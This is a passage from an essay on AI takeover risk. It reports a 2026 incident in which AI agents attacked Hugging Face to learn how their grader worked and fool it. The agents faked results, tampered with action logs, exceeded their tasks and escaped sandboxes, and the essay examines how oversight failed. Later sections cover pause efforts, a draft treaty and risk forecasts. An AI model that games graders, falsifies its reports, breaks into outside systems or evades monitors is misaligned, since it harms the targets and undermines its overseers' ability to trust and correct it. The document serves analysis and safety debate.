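Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They didn't submit them because they believed a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended method. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI gives more weight to another motive, finding ready-made solutions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read the records, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

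METR had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the results closely.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
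| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The behavior in the third row looks like instrumental convergence. Two-thirds of the agents sought general-purpose resources that nobody had told them to acquire, because these might help with a narrow goal. But the agents didn't behave as if they valued their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments likely to crash their runs or make them fail their tasks, so that others could learn something. This unselfishness shouldn't reassure people who worry about a takeover, because AI systems that cooperate could take over more easily than systems that each look after themselves.

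The agents also showed awareness that they had exceeded their task. One wrote that attacking an outside company was not part of the job, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. A few agents held back, including one that refused to join the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would amount to manipulating a real person. METR found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

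Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. His account fits METR's findings and the argument about power-seeking, which doesn't depend on AI systems being hostile.

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the hidden original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This kind of cheating became more common during the training runs behind the research model, as did probing of off-limits systems. This is direct evidence for one of the preconditions for takeover, that an AI's aims differ from its developers'. OpenAI saw the trend only when it looked back after the attack. METR was not asked to study the causes, but according to The Decoder, it wants independent investigators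 of future incidents to do so and to find out whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse.

### How the attack was found and ended

OpenAI did not stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced three days later that someone had attacked it.

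By 19 July, agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's security team received the decisive alert that day, although it was not about the Hugging Face incident. On 20 July, investigators realised that the stolen login details they had found were the ones Hugging Face was investigating. OpenAI ended the tests that day, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It later announced broader pauses.

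It could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI's own report gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
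- On 5 July, after the package store had crashed, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents had found a new way out by the next day.

The alarms worked, but people misjudged what they meant. Improving judgement is easier than developing a new technology, and OpenAI's staff will presumably take the next such alarm more seriously. However, the agents made little effort to hide from humans, and a more capable system that did might not set off an alarm.

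The agents tried to hide from the automated grader. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked results. All the fakes METR found were small experiments. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the records its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR received different records.

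METR's investigation shows how difficult oversight has become. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, even though agents running on the same model had joined the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report, though METR says that any omission important to its conclusions is noted.

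OpenAI argues that safeguards in its commercial products would have caught the behaviour. In tests after the incident, the instructions and software it uses for those products cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. A second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are preliminary results from the company itself, on a kind of attack it already knew about, but the size of the reduction suggests that ordinary customers face much less risk than the incident might imply.

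But OpenAI had turned these safeguards off, and AISI had turned off similar ones, to find out how dangerous the models could be. Evaluators will want to know this about every new model, so a system able to take over might get its first opportunity during a safety test, before any of the protections that customers rely on are in place.

One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The attack was unusually easy to learn from because the agents wrote down their plans in words that people could read, which a later system might not do.

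### Training the behaviour away

If misbehaviour comes partly from training, better training might remove it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of this idea. They taught o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, to recall a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

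After the training, the models' output more often included statements that they were probably in a test. The researchers found that this test awareness itself reduced covert actions, so it may account for some of the improvement, though they could not tell how much. A developer who relied only on the lower rate of covert actions might therefore release a model that behaves worse with customers than it did in testing.

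In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of AI failure, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted). For each failure, five automated researchers read the literature, proposed training methods to reduce it and tested them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per round. They worked for up to 48 hours and shared their results as they went.

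The automated researchers made progress on all ten failures. To check that the improvement was real, Chen and colleagues used a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen, and the leading method beat the untrained model on it every time. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better than no training in almost all the longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Variety in the tests mattered, because when the automated researchers had only one benchmark to aim at, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

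The automated researchers' best methods also beat the best human ideas on the seven failures for which Chen and colleagues had collected ideas from specialists. The comparison favors the automated researchers, because their figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 specialists had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

The study is good evidence that developers can reduce many known failures quickly and cheaply. It is weaker evidence about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because its main target models were far less capable, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Chen and colleagues also ran the method on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The results were encouraging, but they caution that these cover only the ten failures they measured.

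Chen and colleagues' monitoring system also caught automated researchers cheating in about 38 of 1,601 research runs (2.4 percent). Some resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, for example, or used forbidden test data and hid it from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. They could recognise cheating because they had fixed the rules and benchmarks in advance, and they chose failures that were easy to measure for that reason. No such benchmark exists for the failure that matters most for a takeover, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well, because a system with that flaw would pass.

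## Attempts to slow or stop advanced AI

Nobody can yet test whether an AI system will behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, so some people want developers to hold off building such systems until a test exists. They have tried open letters, company pledges, pauses in training, a voluntary accord and diplomacy. These attempts all concern the first step in the argument for inevitability, that somebody will build systems able to take over. By December 2026 they had delayed some models by days or weeks but had not prevented any kind of AI from being built.

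### Letters and petitions

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly.

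*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that "there was no pause". Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, announced a new AI company in July. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April that his company wasn't yet training GPT-5, so a pause might not have set it back much, but he didn't promise one.

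The letter's failure is only weak evidence that a pause was impossible. The institute couldn't penalise a company for carrying on or assure it that its rivals would stop if it did, and no government tried to do either.

In October 2025 the same institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped work on the next models for six months, whereas this prohibition could last forever but would let companies keep improving weaker systems. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

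A similar demand has reached Congress. According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which had not become law as of December, would outlaw superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Unlike a petition, a law could bind every company in the United States. But President Trump could veto it, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

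Employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. They have more leverage than most petitioners because they can resign or refuse to work on a model, but only their managers can halt a training run.

### Pledges and pauses by companies

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

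In the models of competition, a company behaves this way when it expects its rivals to race. This also shows how weak a unilateral pledge is, since Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone's permission. A law, or a contract with a penalty, would have been harder to drop just when keeping it became a burden.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one measure it could adopt alone. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. The evaluators could help rivals check on each other, but neither company promised to slow down.

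By then both companies had stopped some work because of the summer's break-ins. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

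OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways onto the live internet, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI also cut off internet access before resuming training.

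So even a short pause can produce real safety work, but this one did not make OpenAI's systems secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that in October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

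In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI itself said, more mildly, that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done.

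OpenAI cancelled a finished model despite being in a race, and customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have launched. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's most capable for complex professional work. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, a rating the company had never given a public model before. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

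### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX) signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors reviews the results.

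None of those four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop it. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the company's own directors decide what to do about it.

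The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold the first board reviews by then. The accord could still make a later halt easier, because auditors who already know a company's computers and records could check whether it had stopped.

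Existing law gives the US government stronger tools than appeals to moral obligation, because fines or damages would make racing to build advanced AI more expensive. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies and can compel testimony. A federal task force is also considering whether liability laws could make companies pay for harm their systems cause.

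### The US–China dialogue

Any lasting halt to advanced AI would need the cooperation of both the American and Chinese governments. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them an "AI Dialogue". The difference is mostly in wording, because Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for all kinds of AI.

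In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the work had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI "under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

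A warning channel could stop either country from mistaking a runaway AI system in the other for an attack, and shared testing methods would help the governments agree on what counts as dangerous. The dialogue is an early step towards the trust that a treaty would need, but neither measure restricts development or gives one country the right to inspect the other. The United States also continues to limit sales of advanced chips to China, and Trump rejects a treaty. He said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

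### How much these attempts delayed

| Attempt | Who could enforce it | Delay by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Nobody | None known |
| 2025 statement on superintelligence | Governments, if they passed laws | None known |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Anthropic | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | 11 days of training |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Two and a half to seven weeks until the next Astra |
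| White House accord | Each company's own board | None required |
| US–China dialogue | Neither government | None required |

The delays in the table are short, but they refute the strongest version of technological determinism, which holds that nobody can alter technology's path. Companies under heavy competitive pressure stopped training runs, and one threw away a model it had planned to sell.

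These pauses do not show that anyone can prevent superintelligence. A company that pauses to repair its security still intends to build the next model, and OpenAI itself decided when to end each of its pauses. No government with leading AI companies has tried to prevent superintelligence, so the fact that nobody has done so does not show that it is impossible. The 2023 letter did not lead to a ban, so a determinist cannot count it as a ban that failed.

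### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a detailed plan for a binding halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be legal, but developers would have to declare them and let inspectors monitor them. People could keep using existing models.

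The plan would also require anyone who owned a cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips to move it to a facility open to monitoring. Member countries would ban research aimed at building superintelligence or at greatly reducing the computing power needed to train models, since such research would weaken the limits. They could also take action against anyone who tried to build superintelligence, including countries that hadn't joined.

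Slowing or stopping advanced AI by tracking the chips it needs is conceivable because so few firms can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three companies make almost all the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow them to data centres, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

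They would also have to find out what the chips were doing, which they couldn't tell from outside the building. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and that the owner give inspectors a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the run and check whether the results matched the fingerprints. A developer who had secretly trained a larger model would have to explain what the chips had been doing during that time.

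### What could undermine a halt

How easily someone could cheat depends on how many chips they can hide. Suppose an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Hidden chips | Electricity | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours |

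A cluster of 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, so satellites and power companies could help find it. Sixteen chips would be easy to hide but too slow to matter much. The hard cases are clusters of intermediate size. A thousand chips, for example, would fit inside an ordinary commercial building and could break the limit in a month.

Anyone cheating on a treaty to limit advanced AI would have many chips to hide. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. If China joined a treaty, its own officials would look for such chips, which they are not required to do under the export controls. But millions of chips are already in use around the world, and inspectors would first have to find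 them. Developers are also learning to train one model at several distant sites, so a cheat might not need to gather all the chips in one building.

Better algorithms would undermine the treaty more slowly, but they would be harder to stop. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, performance that takes 20 times the treaty's limit today would be achievable within the limit in just under three years. A halt would probably slow this progress too, because researchers test new algorithms on large numbers of chips. Still, a few people can come up with a new idea using only a whiteboard, and inspectors can't track ideas the way they track chips. The coalition could lower its limits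 as algorithms improved, but then it would have to regulate smaller and smaller computers.

A treaty could plausibly delay superintelligence for years. Preventing it permanently would be much harder, because the signatories would have to keep finding hidden chips and suppressing new methods for as long as superintelligence remained possible.

### Objections to a halt

Some critics fear the power that enforcement would create. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to have them. He was writing about national licensing, but the objection applies at least as well to a global coalition that decides who may own chips and which research is legal. The draft treaty partly answers the objection because it would bar everyone, including governments,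 from building a more powerful model. But the treaty would still give officials a reason to read researchers' work and search private buildings, perhaps for decades. Courts and a political opposition would need to check an inspectorate with that much authority, and China has neither independent of the ruling party.

Other critics think the real danger is already here. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, says there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the threat comes from the people who control the software. If she is right, a ban on superintelligence would not address that threat, but limiting the largest companies' computing power might reduce it.

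A more direct harm of delay is the loss of AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 6 million more deaths. A takeover that killed everyone would kill about 8.2 billion people. On those assumptions, and counting only people alive now, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of such a takeover by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If AI could prevent all deaths, the figure would be about 0.7 points. Each further year of delay would have to reduce the chance by that much again, so a ten-year halt in which researchers learned nothing after the second year would be hard to justify this way.

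AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that people learn how to align AI by working with capable models, so a pause would leave them studying outdated ones. She also warned that chips would keep accumulating, and that developers could use them to advance quickly as soon as the pause ended. Monitoring chip production could limit that build-up, but her point about learning is harder to answer. OpenAI's 11 days produced useful security fixes, though they don't show whether researchers could solve alignment without more advanced models to study. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the first system able to take over is too dangerous to learn from.

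Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have a duty to act despite such uncertainty. They hold that international law includes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't excuse a failure to prevent irreversible harm. They argue that the human right to life therefore obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. They concede that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires. Even if courts accepted the duty, governments would have to decide whether to fulfil it with a halt or a milder rule.

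### Inevitability in the US Senate

A treaty needs legislators who think it could work. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how US senators talked about AI in six hearings of a Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Her thematic analysis of 15 hours of testimony found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that America must lead in it.

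William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can read the algorithms and copy the software. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the experts' call for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 letter, testified at his hearings.

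Leach concludes that the belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to treat laws that would slow AI as impossible. As she quotes him, he expected no pause because there were no rules, which is odd reasoning from a member of the body that makes them. Dally's argument also has a gap, since a model has to be trained before anyone can copy it, and training one takes large numbers of chips like those his company sells.

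The study interprets what people said and doesn't test whether the belief changed any bill. Leach also mentions lobbying and industry funding of research as ways companies influence regulation. Blumenthal still pursued legislation. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced models, but Congress didn't pass the proposal. The hearings are therefore better evidence that the belief ruled out a pause than that it prevented regulation in general.

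Leach also notes that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but so fragile that strict rules would stall it. Both could be true if American rules stalled American companies while others built the technology anyway. But in that case AI is inevitable only if the United States acts alone, and the witnesses' argument supports seeking an agreement with China rather than doing nothing.

### How the belief can make itself true

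Suppose a bill to halt superintelligence needs 60 votes in the Senate, and 70 senators would like it to pass. Supporting it openly would anger donors, so each senator will do so only if she expects at least 60 votes. If they all believe that superintelligence is inevitable, none expects the bill to succeed and none supports it. It fails, and everyone concludes that the belief was correct. The same 70 senators, with the same preferences, would have passed the bill if they had expected it to succeed.

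Legislators face the same stag hunt as companies, and so do governments dealing with each other. Fisher and Severini described how the belief draws investment into building AI. In politics, it instead discourages the people who might have restrained the builders.

Optimism alone is not enough to bring about a halt. If only 40 senators wanted the bill, it would fail however confident they were. The belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling only where enough people would support a halt if they thought others would. Nobody has measured whether this is true of Congress, let alone of Congress and the Chinese leadership together.

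### Alexandr Wang's criticism

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay criticizing the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. Two days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician had said he used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint. He also complained of "lazy thinking" in the industry, which he said treated superintelligence as inevitable and building it safely as the only problem. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that after a backlash he added, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable".

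Wang thinks the technical obstacles to superintelligence are mostly gone and people could soon build it, but he denies that they have to hand society over to it. TheWrap quotes him as saying that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to depart from the "default path".

Wang gave few details of what that would involve. In his follow-up, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg had called on every laboratory to use most of its computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself. Such a rule would meaningfully constrain recursive self-improvement if anyone checked that laboratories followed it. But a company with a million chips could use 90 percent of them for customers and still have 100,000 left for the research Wang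 fears.

The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang didn't say whether Meta was on the default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of the essay but objected that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to intervene. Fithian proposed immediately halting the training of new frontier models and negotiating an agreement with China. Between January and October, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast from $115 billion to $135 billion, largely to pay for AI infrastructure.

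Meta gave up little when Wang said this, so his words are poor evidence that the company will change course. They matter more as an admission, because an executive who says the path isn't inevitable can't also defend his company's next model by saying that nobody has a choice. He can still say that Meta can't change the path alone, and he seems to believe this, since he appealed to "the whole industry".

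## Forecasts: whether such a catastrophe can be foreseen

Alexandr Wang can, without contradiction, predict that superintelligence is coming and deny that people must lose control, because an event that can be foreseen may still be preventable. A doctor can foresee that an untreated infection will kill a patient, and then cure it. An event can also be both unforeseen and unpreventable, like the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured about 1,500 people.

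Even a perfectly accurate forecast of an AI takeover, like the testimony of the visitor from 2060, wouldn't show that the takeover was inevitable. But knowing that a takeover is inevitable requires knowing that it will happen, so nobody can know it is inevitable if nobody can foresee it.

### Popper on future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history:

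1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The second premise doesn't depend on how good today's methods are. Anyone who could work out now what physicists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a man in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When his listener asks what a wheel is, he has to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub. In describing them he invents the wheel himself, so nobody can invent it later.

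Whether AI systems take over depends on what people learn about building and controlling them. Popper's argument therefore counts against confident predictions of safety as much as those of doom.

But people who don't know the solution to a problem often predict that someone will solve it. In 2022, forecasters predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though none of them knew how to build one. Popper himself accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument is a much smaller problem for "if a company builds superintelligence with today's methods, it will take over" than for "AI will take over".

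### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody can say when superintelligence will arrive or how it would defeat humanity, but they argue that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will go. Vernor Vinge likewise felt surer of the singularity than of the route to it.

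The prediction about ice is easy because physicists know a law under which nearly every path ends in melted ice, and because everyone has watched ice melt. Nobody has observed a superintelligence. Some processes have endpoints that are as hard to predict as their paths. In a Pólya urn, the share of red balls will settle, but nobody can say at the start whether it will be near 10 percent or 90. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate reason to think that advanced AI is like the ice and not like the urn. Their reason is the argument about goals and power, so their forecast is only as good as that argument.

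Other scholars distrust long-range technological forecasts altogether. Fisher and Severini give the examples of the philosopher Margaret Boden, who rejects the long-term thinking behind the singularity, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who deliberately limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting events over the next year or two.

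The median expert gave a 6 percent chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. The gap was proportionally wider on AI, where AI specialists put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Participants also forecast "catastrophes", which Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defines as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

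Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion moved neither side much, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. Participants suggested some practical reasons in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They debated in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

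The participants most worried about AI and those least worried gave similar answers to 45 questions about the nearer future, so the outcomes could do little to show which group was right. They disagreed about what would happen decades later, which no evidence available in 2022 could settle.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields either. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on AI risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The medians also hide wide disagreement. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90 percent of participants' estimates for extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37 percent.

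### The forecasts published in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was set up with 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for slow and rapid progress in AI, and a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr gives the answers with no assumption about progress.

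| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Both groups thought a smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent.

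AI Impacts surveyed a broader group in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent responded, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. In the main question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 26 percent of respondents put the chance at 25 percent or more.

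Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the previous round of the survey and connected it with effective altruism's interest in speculative dangers. Worried researchers may indeed be more likely to respond, but AI Impacts thinks the survey probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Its *FAQ* also reports that four wordings of the question got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5 percent on three and 10 percent on the other.

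A figure of 10 percent can also spread by repetition. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question. He warns that their answers probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts.

### How much the wording matters

The four versions in the *FAQ* were fairly alike, and larger changes in wording can change the answer greatly. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave a median estimate of extinction risk of 5 percent when they answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds with different examples to guide them. Experts are probably less affected by such changes, but nobody has shown how much less.

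A looser definition of catastrophe also produces far higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of leading, within five years of business as usual, to a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The median expert on the institute's panel gave only a 0.3 percent chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that would kill over 800 million people, but the two results are compatible because this threshold is much higher.

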